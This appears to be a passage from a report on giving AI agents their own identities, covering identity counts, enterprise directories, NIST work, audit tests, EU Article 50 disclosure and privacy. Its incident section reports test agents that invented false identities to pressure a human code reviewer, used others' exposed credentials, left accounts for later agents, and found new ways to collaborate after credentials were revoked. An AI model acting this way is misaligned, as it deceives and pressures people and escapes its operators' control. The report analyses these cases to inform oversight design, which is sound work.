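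The choice of what to count can explain much of the gap. Imagine a company with 100 employees and 50 programs, each with one service account, three API keys and two certificates. Counting only service accounts gives one non-human identity for every two employees, while including the keys and certificates gives three for each employee, six times as many. The sample also matters, because a software company that creates servers automatically will have far more machine credentials than a law firm of the same size.

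Even trends within one source can mislead. SC Media's *Non-human identities vastly outpace human accounts by 144:1* reports that Entro's ratio rose from 92 to 144 in a year, an increase of 56%. Cabra puts the growth in non-human identities at 44%. Both figures can be right only if the number of people fell by about 8% or the mix of customers changed.

Palo Alto Networks' figure of 109 identities per person is odder. It includes 79 AI agents, which leaves 30 identities of other kinds. The company's total a year earlier was 82. Unless agents already made up most of that total, the other kinds have fallen sharply, yet its respondents expect machine identities to keep growing. At 79 agents per person, a firm with 1,000 employees would have 79,000 agents, but 58% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey on agent numbers said their organisation had between 1 and 100. The two groups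 are almost certainly counting different things. Some respondents may count every session or credential, while others count only the agents that somebody deliberately set up.

The direction is believable, but the ratios are of little use for planning. A company learns more from its own register, as long as it decides what counts as an agent and sticks to that definition.

### What enterprise directories record

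Large companies already keep employees' accounts in a central directory, and vendors are extending these directories to agents. Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID as a preview in 2025. A developer creates a *blueprint*, a template for one kind of agent, and then creates individual agent identities from it. The blueprint holds the credentials, so the identities don't need their own passwords. An administrator can also apply one policy to every agent made from the blueprint.

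Microsoft also separates the role of an agent's *owner*, who manages its technical settings, from that of its *sponsor*, who answers for why the agent exists and whether it should continue. Other companies could copy this, because the engineer who can replace an agent's key often doesn't know whether the project behind it has ended.

Okta, another login provider, announced a similar product, Okta for AI Agents, the same year. An administrator registers the agent in the directory that lists employees, gives it a human owner and chooses which applications it may connect to.

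These directories work best for systems that rely on them for login. If an administrator disables the assistant in Entra or Okta, it loses access to the company's calendar and files, but nobody tells the regional airline, so the assistant's password there still works. The directory doesn't control the phone number either. A company that buys such a product still has to record outside accounts, numbers and recovery channels under the same agent name, so that someone retiring the agent can find them all.

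### What NIST has published

Companies do not yet have an official US template to follow. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, asks what information an agent's identity needs, whether it should change with each task, and how to issue, update and revoke keys. The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference announcement. The NCCoE has since released a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, and it now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet published a draft project description, which would set out what it intends to build or test.

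NIST has moved faster on related work. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. It is also publishing a series of posts on agent identity. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October. NIST's broader AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, encourages industry to develop common standards and open protocols for agents.

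An operator can already use the concept paper's questions as a list of decisions to make. If it writes down what identifies an agent, how long that identity lasts and who can revoke its keys, it will have less to change when official guidance arrives.

### How an auditor could check the register

An auditor should test the register as well as read it, because a complete register can still be useless in an emergency. Some of the tests below adapt measures from Palo Alto Networks' *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026), which recommends timing how long a company takes to list its machine identities and to revoke an agent's credentials.

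| Test | A good result |
|---|---|
| Ask for a full list of agents and their credentials | It arrives within hours |
| Pick 20 agents from phone bills, login records and vaults, and look for them in the register | All 20 are there |
| Contact the listed owners | They still work there and can say what the agent is for |
| Compare a few agents' permissions at each service with their entries | They match, and the agent has used each one recently |
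| Choose one logged action and ask who requested it | The log identifies both the agent and the person |
| Revoke a test agent's access without warning | It loses all access within minutes, including at outside services |
| Check agents whose projects have ended | Their credentials fail, and each number was released last |

The revocation test is worth running because managers tend to be optimistic about containing a compromised agent. In Palo Alto Networks' survey, 91% believed they could do so quickly, but the company reports that only 37% had the means to revoke an agent's credentials.

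For the last test, the auditor should check lists of finished projects and of agents that haven't logged in for two months, rather than rely on the register's list of retired agents. If nobody noticed that an agent should have retired, the register still shows it as active. In the 300-agent company, a random check of 20 of the year's 180 retirements would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the 18 that went wrong. A check of five would miss all of them more than half the time.

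## Whether identities of their own make agents easier or harder to oversee

A register helps a company keep track of its own agents, but it doesn't help a hotel clerk in Lisbon who gets three contradictory emails from Ruth's assistant and wants someone to stop them. Supporters of agent identities think they would help both. Critics think that every new account, number and inbox gives an agent another place to act unobserved. Very little of the evidence so far comes from agents whose operators gave them accounts on purpose.

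### Tracing an agent, stopping it and finding its owner

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed proposal for agent IDs. It compared an ID to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can link to that plane's maintenance and incident history. An agent's ID would contain a unique identifier for one *instance* of an AI system, roughly one user's continuing session with it. The ID would also contain or link to information such as the name of the company that runs the system or a record of past incidents.

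Suppose Ruth's assistant malfunctions and floods a hotel, two airlines and a travel forum with messages. If it has shown all four the same ID, each can block it and complain to the company that runs it. The company sees from the ID that all four complaints have the same cause and shuts the assistant down. Ruth keeps her own accounts. Without an ID, the forum could cancel the assistant's API key or block its network address, but the assistant could carry on at a fifth site, and nobody could easily connect the complaints.

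An agent-owned account provides part of this, but it identifies the assistant at only one service. The ID that Chan and colleagues propose would also link the airline account to the forum account and the mailbox, which would make it more useful to investigators but also more intrusive for Ruth.

Chan and colleagues also imagine an agent that creates several others to make scam phone calls. If each caller's ID records which agent created it, the police can trace one call back to the person behind them all. They concede that the police could often do this by tracing network addresses, so IDs might only save time. A scammer could also choose a company that doesn't issue IDs, or run the agents on a private computer. Chan and colleagues suggest that phone companies could require an ID before connecting an agent, though they would first have to recognise that the customer is an agent.

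To tie agents' actions to responsible humans, Ramil and colleagues propose keeping two records for each agent. An *ownership* record names the person responsible for the agent, and a *delegation* record lists what the agent may do and until when. Both depend on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. In their example, Alice lets her trading bot make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days, and any trade above $10,000 has to wait about 13 minutes. If she withdraws her permission, the withdrawal takes about four minutes to become final. This leaves her just under nine minutes to act on a large trade, so the delay helps only if someone is watching the bot.

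*AICID* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems that write scientific papers. To register a system, its operator would have to log in with an ORCID, the identifier that human researchers use. If the system's paper turned out to contain fabricated data, readers could look up the person responsible.

Finding the owner doesn't guarantee compensation. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their records can establish who is liable, but can't make an owner who uses a pseudonym pay more than the deposit locked in beforehand. Any further compensation would have to come through the courts, which would need the owner's real name.

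### How an identity can hide an agent

Critics first object that an agent's accounts can outlast the task they were opened for. If nobody closes the airline account after Ruth's trip, any agent that has the credentials can still use it.

Having its own accounts can also hide an agent's work from its operator. Ruth's employer can check the logs of its own systems to see when the assistant reads her calendar. But when the assistant posts on a travel forum from its own account, the forum has the record and no particular duty to share it. The employer may have no record of the post unless it also logs the assistant's browser.

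An agent's account also looks like a person's if it isn't labeled, so an agent with ten unlabeled accounts could pose as ten satisfied guests recommending the same hotel. An agent that can use only Ruth's login can still embarrass her badly, but it can't pose as several people.

The last worry is that giving an agent its own identity can make it less clear who is to blame when something goes wrong. If the assistant has a name and an email address, "the agent booked it" can sound like an explanation. The operator is still legally responsible, but a customer may spend weeks dealing with support staff who talk as if nobody were. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says she thinks the phrase "going rogue" can also obscure the human decisions that made an incident possible. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National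 Cyber Security Centre, argues that people must take responsibility for agents because people create them and give them tasks.

Supporters of ownership records want the same thing as the critics, but the two groups disagree about whether naming an agent makes its owner easier to find or easier to overlook.

### Agents that invented or took identities

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that an agent had created false online identities during one of its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used several false identities to pressure the person reviewing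 the code, who refused. One agent also left behind accounts with instructions for using them, and later agents found and reused the accounts.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the 43 runs that used it (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The Mythos figure is hard to generalise from because the nine runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left.

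The conditions were also unusual. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Some faulty task prompts led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, but in other runs agents overstepped the limits even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to deceive people.

AISI found no resulting harm and no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. It saw only a few events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. It is also unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real, and how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. AISI plans an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

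Lacsina reports in *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident* that OpenAI disclosed in late July that an experimental agent in one of its security tests had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four online services.

Nobody had issued these identities to the agents. AISI's agent invented its own, and OpenAI's used credentials that belonged to others, so the incidents can't show that an agent with an official airline account is more likely to misbehave. They show that some agents can acquire identities without permission, and that a later agent can use an abandoned account. An operator who forgets to close an issued account creates the same opportunity.

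The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July because of unusual network traffic and stopped every run within about an hour. Martin told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. An ID might have helped the reviewer find out whom to contact, but somebody still had to watch what the agents did.

### Four disagreements that evidence could settle

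#### Who holds the recovery channel

Ruth's employer can take back the airline account without the assistant's cooperation if it controls the mailbox that can reset the assistant's passwords. If reset messages go only to the assistant's own inbox, the employer may have to persuade the airline to lock the assistant out. Supporters of agent accounts tend to assume that the operator will control password resets, and critics worry that it won't.

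The study of recycled phone numbers described earlier shows how easily control of an account can pass to whoever holds its recovery number. There is less evidence about agents. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left there, but AISI hadn't set up the accounts there itself, so it probably couldn't have arranged in advance to recover them.

A drill would provide better evidence. Researchers could ask operators to lock a test agent out of all its accounts without its help, and record how many accounts each operator recovered and how long it took. They could compare operators that have a separate recovery mailbox with those that rely on the agent's inbox. If operators with a separate mailbox nearly always finished within an hour, critics would have little reason to object to accounts set up that way. Operators needn't wait for the results before adding a separate mailbox, because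 it is cheap.

#### Whether the operator can list every account

An operator can't oversee an account it doesn't know about. Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that the basic compliance task for a company providing agents is to make an exhaustive inventory of each agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

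Companies don't seem close to this yet. Most respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had found at least one unknown agent in the past year, and presumably hadn't known about its accounts either. AISI had transcripts of its runs and still needed automated scanning, expert analysis and several days to work out what had happened. It is now checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed. An ordinary company may have much poorer records than AISI.

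The same problem can arise when an agent borrows a person's account. If Ruth lends the assistant her mailbox, it can use her address to sign up for services she has never heard of. A fair comparison would count the accounts that operators miss under each arrangement.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice, and a company could use the same method on accounts. Suppose one team searches phone bills and payment records and finds 40 agent accounts. A second team searches mailboxes for welcome messages and finds 50, of which 25 are also on the first team's list. The first team therefore found half of the accounts that the second team did. If it found about half of all the accounts, the estimate is:

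total accounts = 40 × 50 ÷ 25 = 80

Together the teams have found 65 different accounts, and they have probably missed about 15 more. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent. If an account without a phone number or payment is also less likely to produce a welcome message, the real total will be higher. Comparing companies that issue agents their own accounts with companies that lend them logins could still show which group loses track of more accounts.

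#### Whether a service can find someone responsible

An ID is useful to the hotel clerk only if it leads to the right person or company. Chan and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter the ID on its way to the hotel, forge a new one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures deal with alteration and forgery. To stop someone from reusing a genuine ID, the system also has to tie it to each message the agent sends. Even then, an owner could lend the ID to someone else.

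Copying agents makes oversight harder. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can enforce one ID per running agent unless the ID is tied to particular hardware. Ramil and colleagues instead try to detect a swapped model from its behaviour. In their example, a bot normally responds in 200 milliseconds, and the system raises an alarm if the response time drifts by more than 45 milliseconds, as it does at 280. A slow network could also trigger the alarm, and a swapped model that stayed within the limit would escape notice.

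Existing credentials are a poor substitute for agent IDs. The IETF's *AID-1* (2026), an early draft for a new agent identifier, points out that model names and API credentials don't by themselves establish who an agent is or what authority it has. Banks have trouble telling agents apart when customers lend the agents their logins. That is a good argument against borrowed logins, but it doesn't show that IDs would help banks identify the right owner.

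An ID that points to the wrong person can be worse than no ID. Chan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on stolen or forged IDs could lead to accusations against innocent users who lack the expertise to defend themselves. They don't think an ID should be the only evidence in an investigation.

Researchers could test this with staged complaints. They would report a sample of test agents to the services those agents use, and record how many complaints reached someone who accepted responsibility, how many reached the wrong person and how long it took. The time matters because IDs may mainly make investigations faster, as in the scam-call example. Researchers could also count unanswered complaints, since a company that runs agents can ignore them.

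#### Whether official accounts replace unofficial ones

Supporters argue that an agent with an accepted account has less reason to pretend to be a person. But the agent that wrote to Schneier reported that sites treated it like a scraper even when it identified itself as an agent, so an honest identity may not help unless services accept it. Critics reply that an agent with an inbox and a phone number has what it needs to open more accounts. Issuing accounts could reduce impersonation on sites that accept agents while leaving more forgotten accounts elsewhere.

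The AISI case offers only limited support for giving agents their own identities. The agent used several false identities to pressure a reviewer, which it couldn't have done with one honest account. Scientific American also reports that OpenAI's agents had shared credentials through an internal company system. After the company revoked the credentials and deleted the shared space, the agents found another way to collaborate. An agent may therefore look for unofficial routes even when its operator controls the official ones. But neither case involved a comparison between agents that had a legitimate alternative and agents that didn't.

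Researchers could safely compare agents with and without official accounts on a closed network with imitation websites. They would randomly divide the agents into two groups, give official accounts to only one group, set both groups the same tasks, and count any other accounts the agents opened or used. They could also vary whether the websites accept agents that disclose they are AI.

The experiment would need to be large. Suppose agents without official accounts set up unofficial ones in 8% of runs, and issuing official accounts cut that to 4%. Researchers would need about 550 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, or about 1,100 runs in total, nine times as many as in AISI's exercise. The 8% is the share of AISI's runs with any unsanctioned action. The rate for ordinary office tasks would probably be much lower, so the experiment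 would have to be even larger.

### What Article 50 requires an agent to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI. In its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the European Commission interprets this as requiring agents that make bookings, handle correspondence or buy things to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting.

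The duty falls on the *provider*, the company that offers the agent under its own name. An employer that builds an agent for its own use is also a provider. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from some duties, but it doesn't exempt the companies that supply the AI. If Ruth uses a commercial agent to plan a holiday, the provider must still ensure that the agent discloses that it is an AI.

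Applied to her assistant, the guidelines seem to lead to these results:

| Situation | Disclosure under Article 50 |
|---|---|
| The assistant emails a hotel clerk | Yes, at the latest in the first message |
| It phones the hotel | Yes, with a spoken statement at the start |
| It drafts an email that Ruth properly reviews and sends | No separate disclosure, because Ruth is the one corresponding |
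| It fills in a form that only software will read | Probably not, though the website's terms may require it |
| It exchanges data with another agent, and no person will see the output | No |
| The clerk asks whether the sender is human | Yes, even if it has already disclosed that it is an AI |

The information has to be clear where the person will see or hear it. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a hidden mark that only software can read. The guidelines also rule out vague terms such as "assistant". An email signed "Ruth's assistant" would fall short, since a human assistant could sign the same way. "I am an AI agent booking travel for Ruth" would be better.

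An agent doesn't have to disclose that it is an AI when this is obvious to the person dealing with it. The Commission wants providers to use this exception only where there is almost no doubt, such as with an internal tool for trained staff who know they are using AI. A provider often can't predict whether its agent will reach a person, so the agent should disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to reach one.

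Authorities can enforce the disclosure duty now. The European Commission (2026) announced that its enforcement powers and those of national authorities would start on 2 August. Older systems had until 2 December to comply with a separate rule on marking AI-generated content. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that this delay didn't cover systems that interact directly with people. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation.

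The legal basis for naming the person behind the agent is weaker. Article 50 itself requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. The Commission adds that people should also be told whom the agent acts for, because they need to know who has delegated authority and who is accountable. Its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

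Article 50 protects people who talk to agents, so it helps the hotel clerk more than the airline's computer. An agent can complete many sign-up forms without reaching a person. The article also does little about an agent that lies. The guidelines mention credentials and digital wallets as ways to prove an agent's identity, but under them disclosure should be verifiable only "to the extent feasible". Where it can't be verified, the clerk has to trust the agent's claim that it works for Ruth.

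### The privacy cost of naming every owner

A rule that ties every agent to a named person would make complaints easier to resolve, but it would also create a detailed record of that person's life. Suppose Ruth has a personal agent that books a medical appointment, looks for a new job and donates to a political party. If it shows the same ID each time, the clinic, the recruiter and the party could combine their records and learn things that she told only one of them. An ID without her name wouldn't fully protect her, because the times and details of the agent's activities might still identify her.

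Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across websites. They also worry that companies might add information about users to an ID because it seems to predict fraud, then unfairly refuse some people service. Advertisers, political campaigns and governments could try to influence particular agents, and through them their users. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to pick out particular agents and the people behind them.

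Records of ownership create their own risks. If the company that runs the agents keeps a list of which ID belongs to which user, an intruder could steal it or a government could demand it. A public ledger doesn't depend on one company, but mistakes and old connections are hard to erase from it. Ramil and colleagues keep sensitive data off their ledger, but their checks on a bot's behaviour still require it to disclose measurements such as response times. They acknowledge that competitors could use these measurements to work out the bot's trading strategy.

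One way to reduce the privacy risk is to give the agent a different ID at each service, such as the clinic and the recruiter, and let only its provider connect them. If the agent flooded several sites with messages, each site could report the ID it saw, and the provider could tell that they all belonged to one agent. A site could report the agent without learning whose it was, as a witness can report a car by its number plate. The provider would reveal Ruth's name only when the law required it.

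This preserves most of the benefit for someone with a complaint, but only if the provider answers complaints and protects its list. It also fits poorly with the Commission's view that an agent should disclose whom it acts for. The clerk who holds a room for Ruth needs her name anyway, but a shop doesn't need it to answer a question about suitcases, so it would be excessive for her agent to give it.

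Work agents raise fewer difficulties because they can often name the operator instead of the employee. When Ruth's assistant asks an airline about group fares, the airline needs to know which company is asking and how to reach it. The company can keep its own record of which employee made the request. A person who runs an agent at home has no employer to name in their place, so the same rule would expose them far more.

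The amount of identification should also depend on what the agent does. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most justified where agents make large financial transactions or contact people. They recommend only limited experiments for now. They wouldn't exclude agents without an ID, though a service could limit how many requests those agents make. They fear that if such agents were excluded, agents with IDs might deal mainly with one another, and people would have to give up privacy to take part. Under their approach, Ruth's agent could look up fares anonymously, though perhaps slowly, and would have to identify someone responsible only to buy a ticket.
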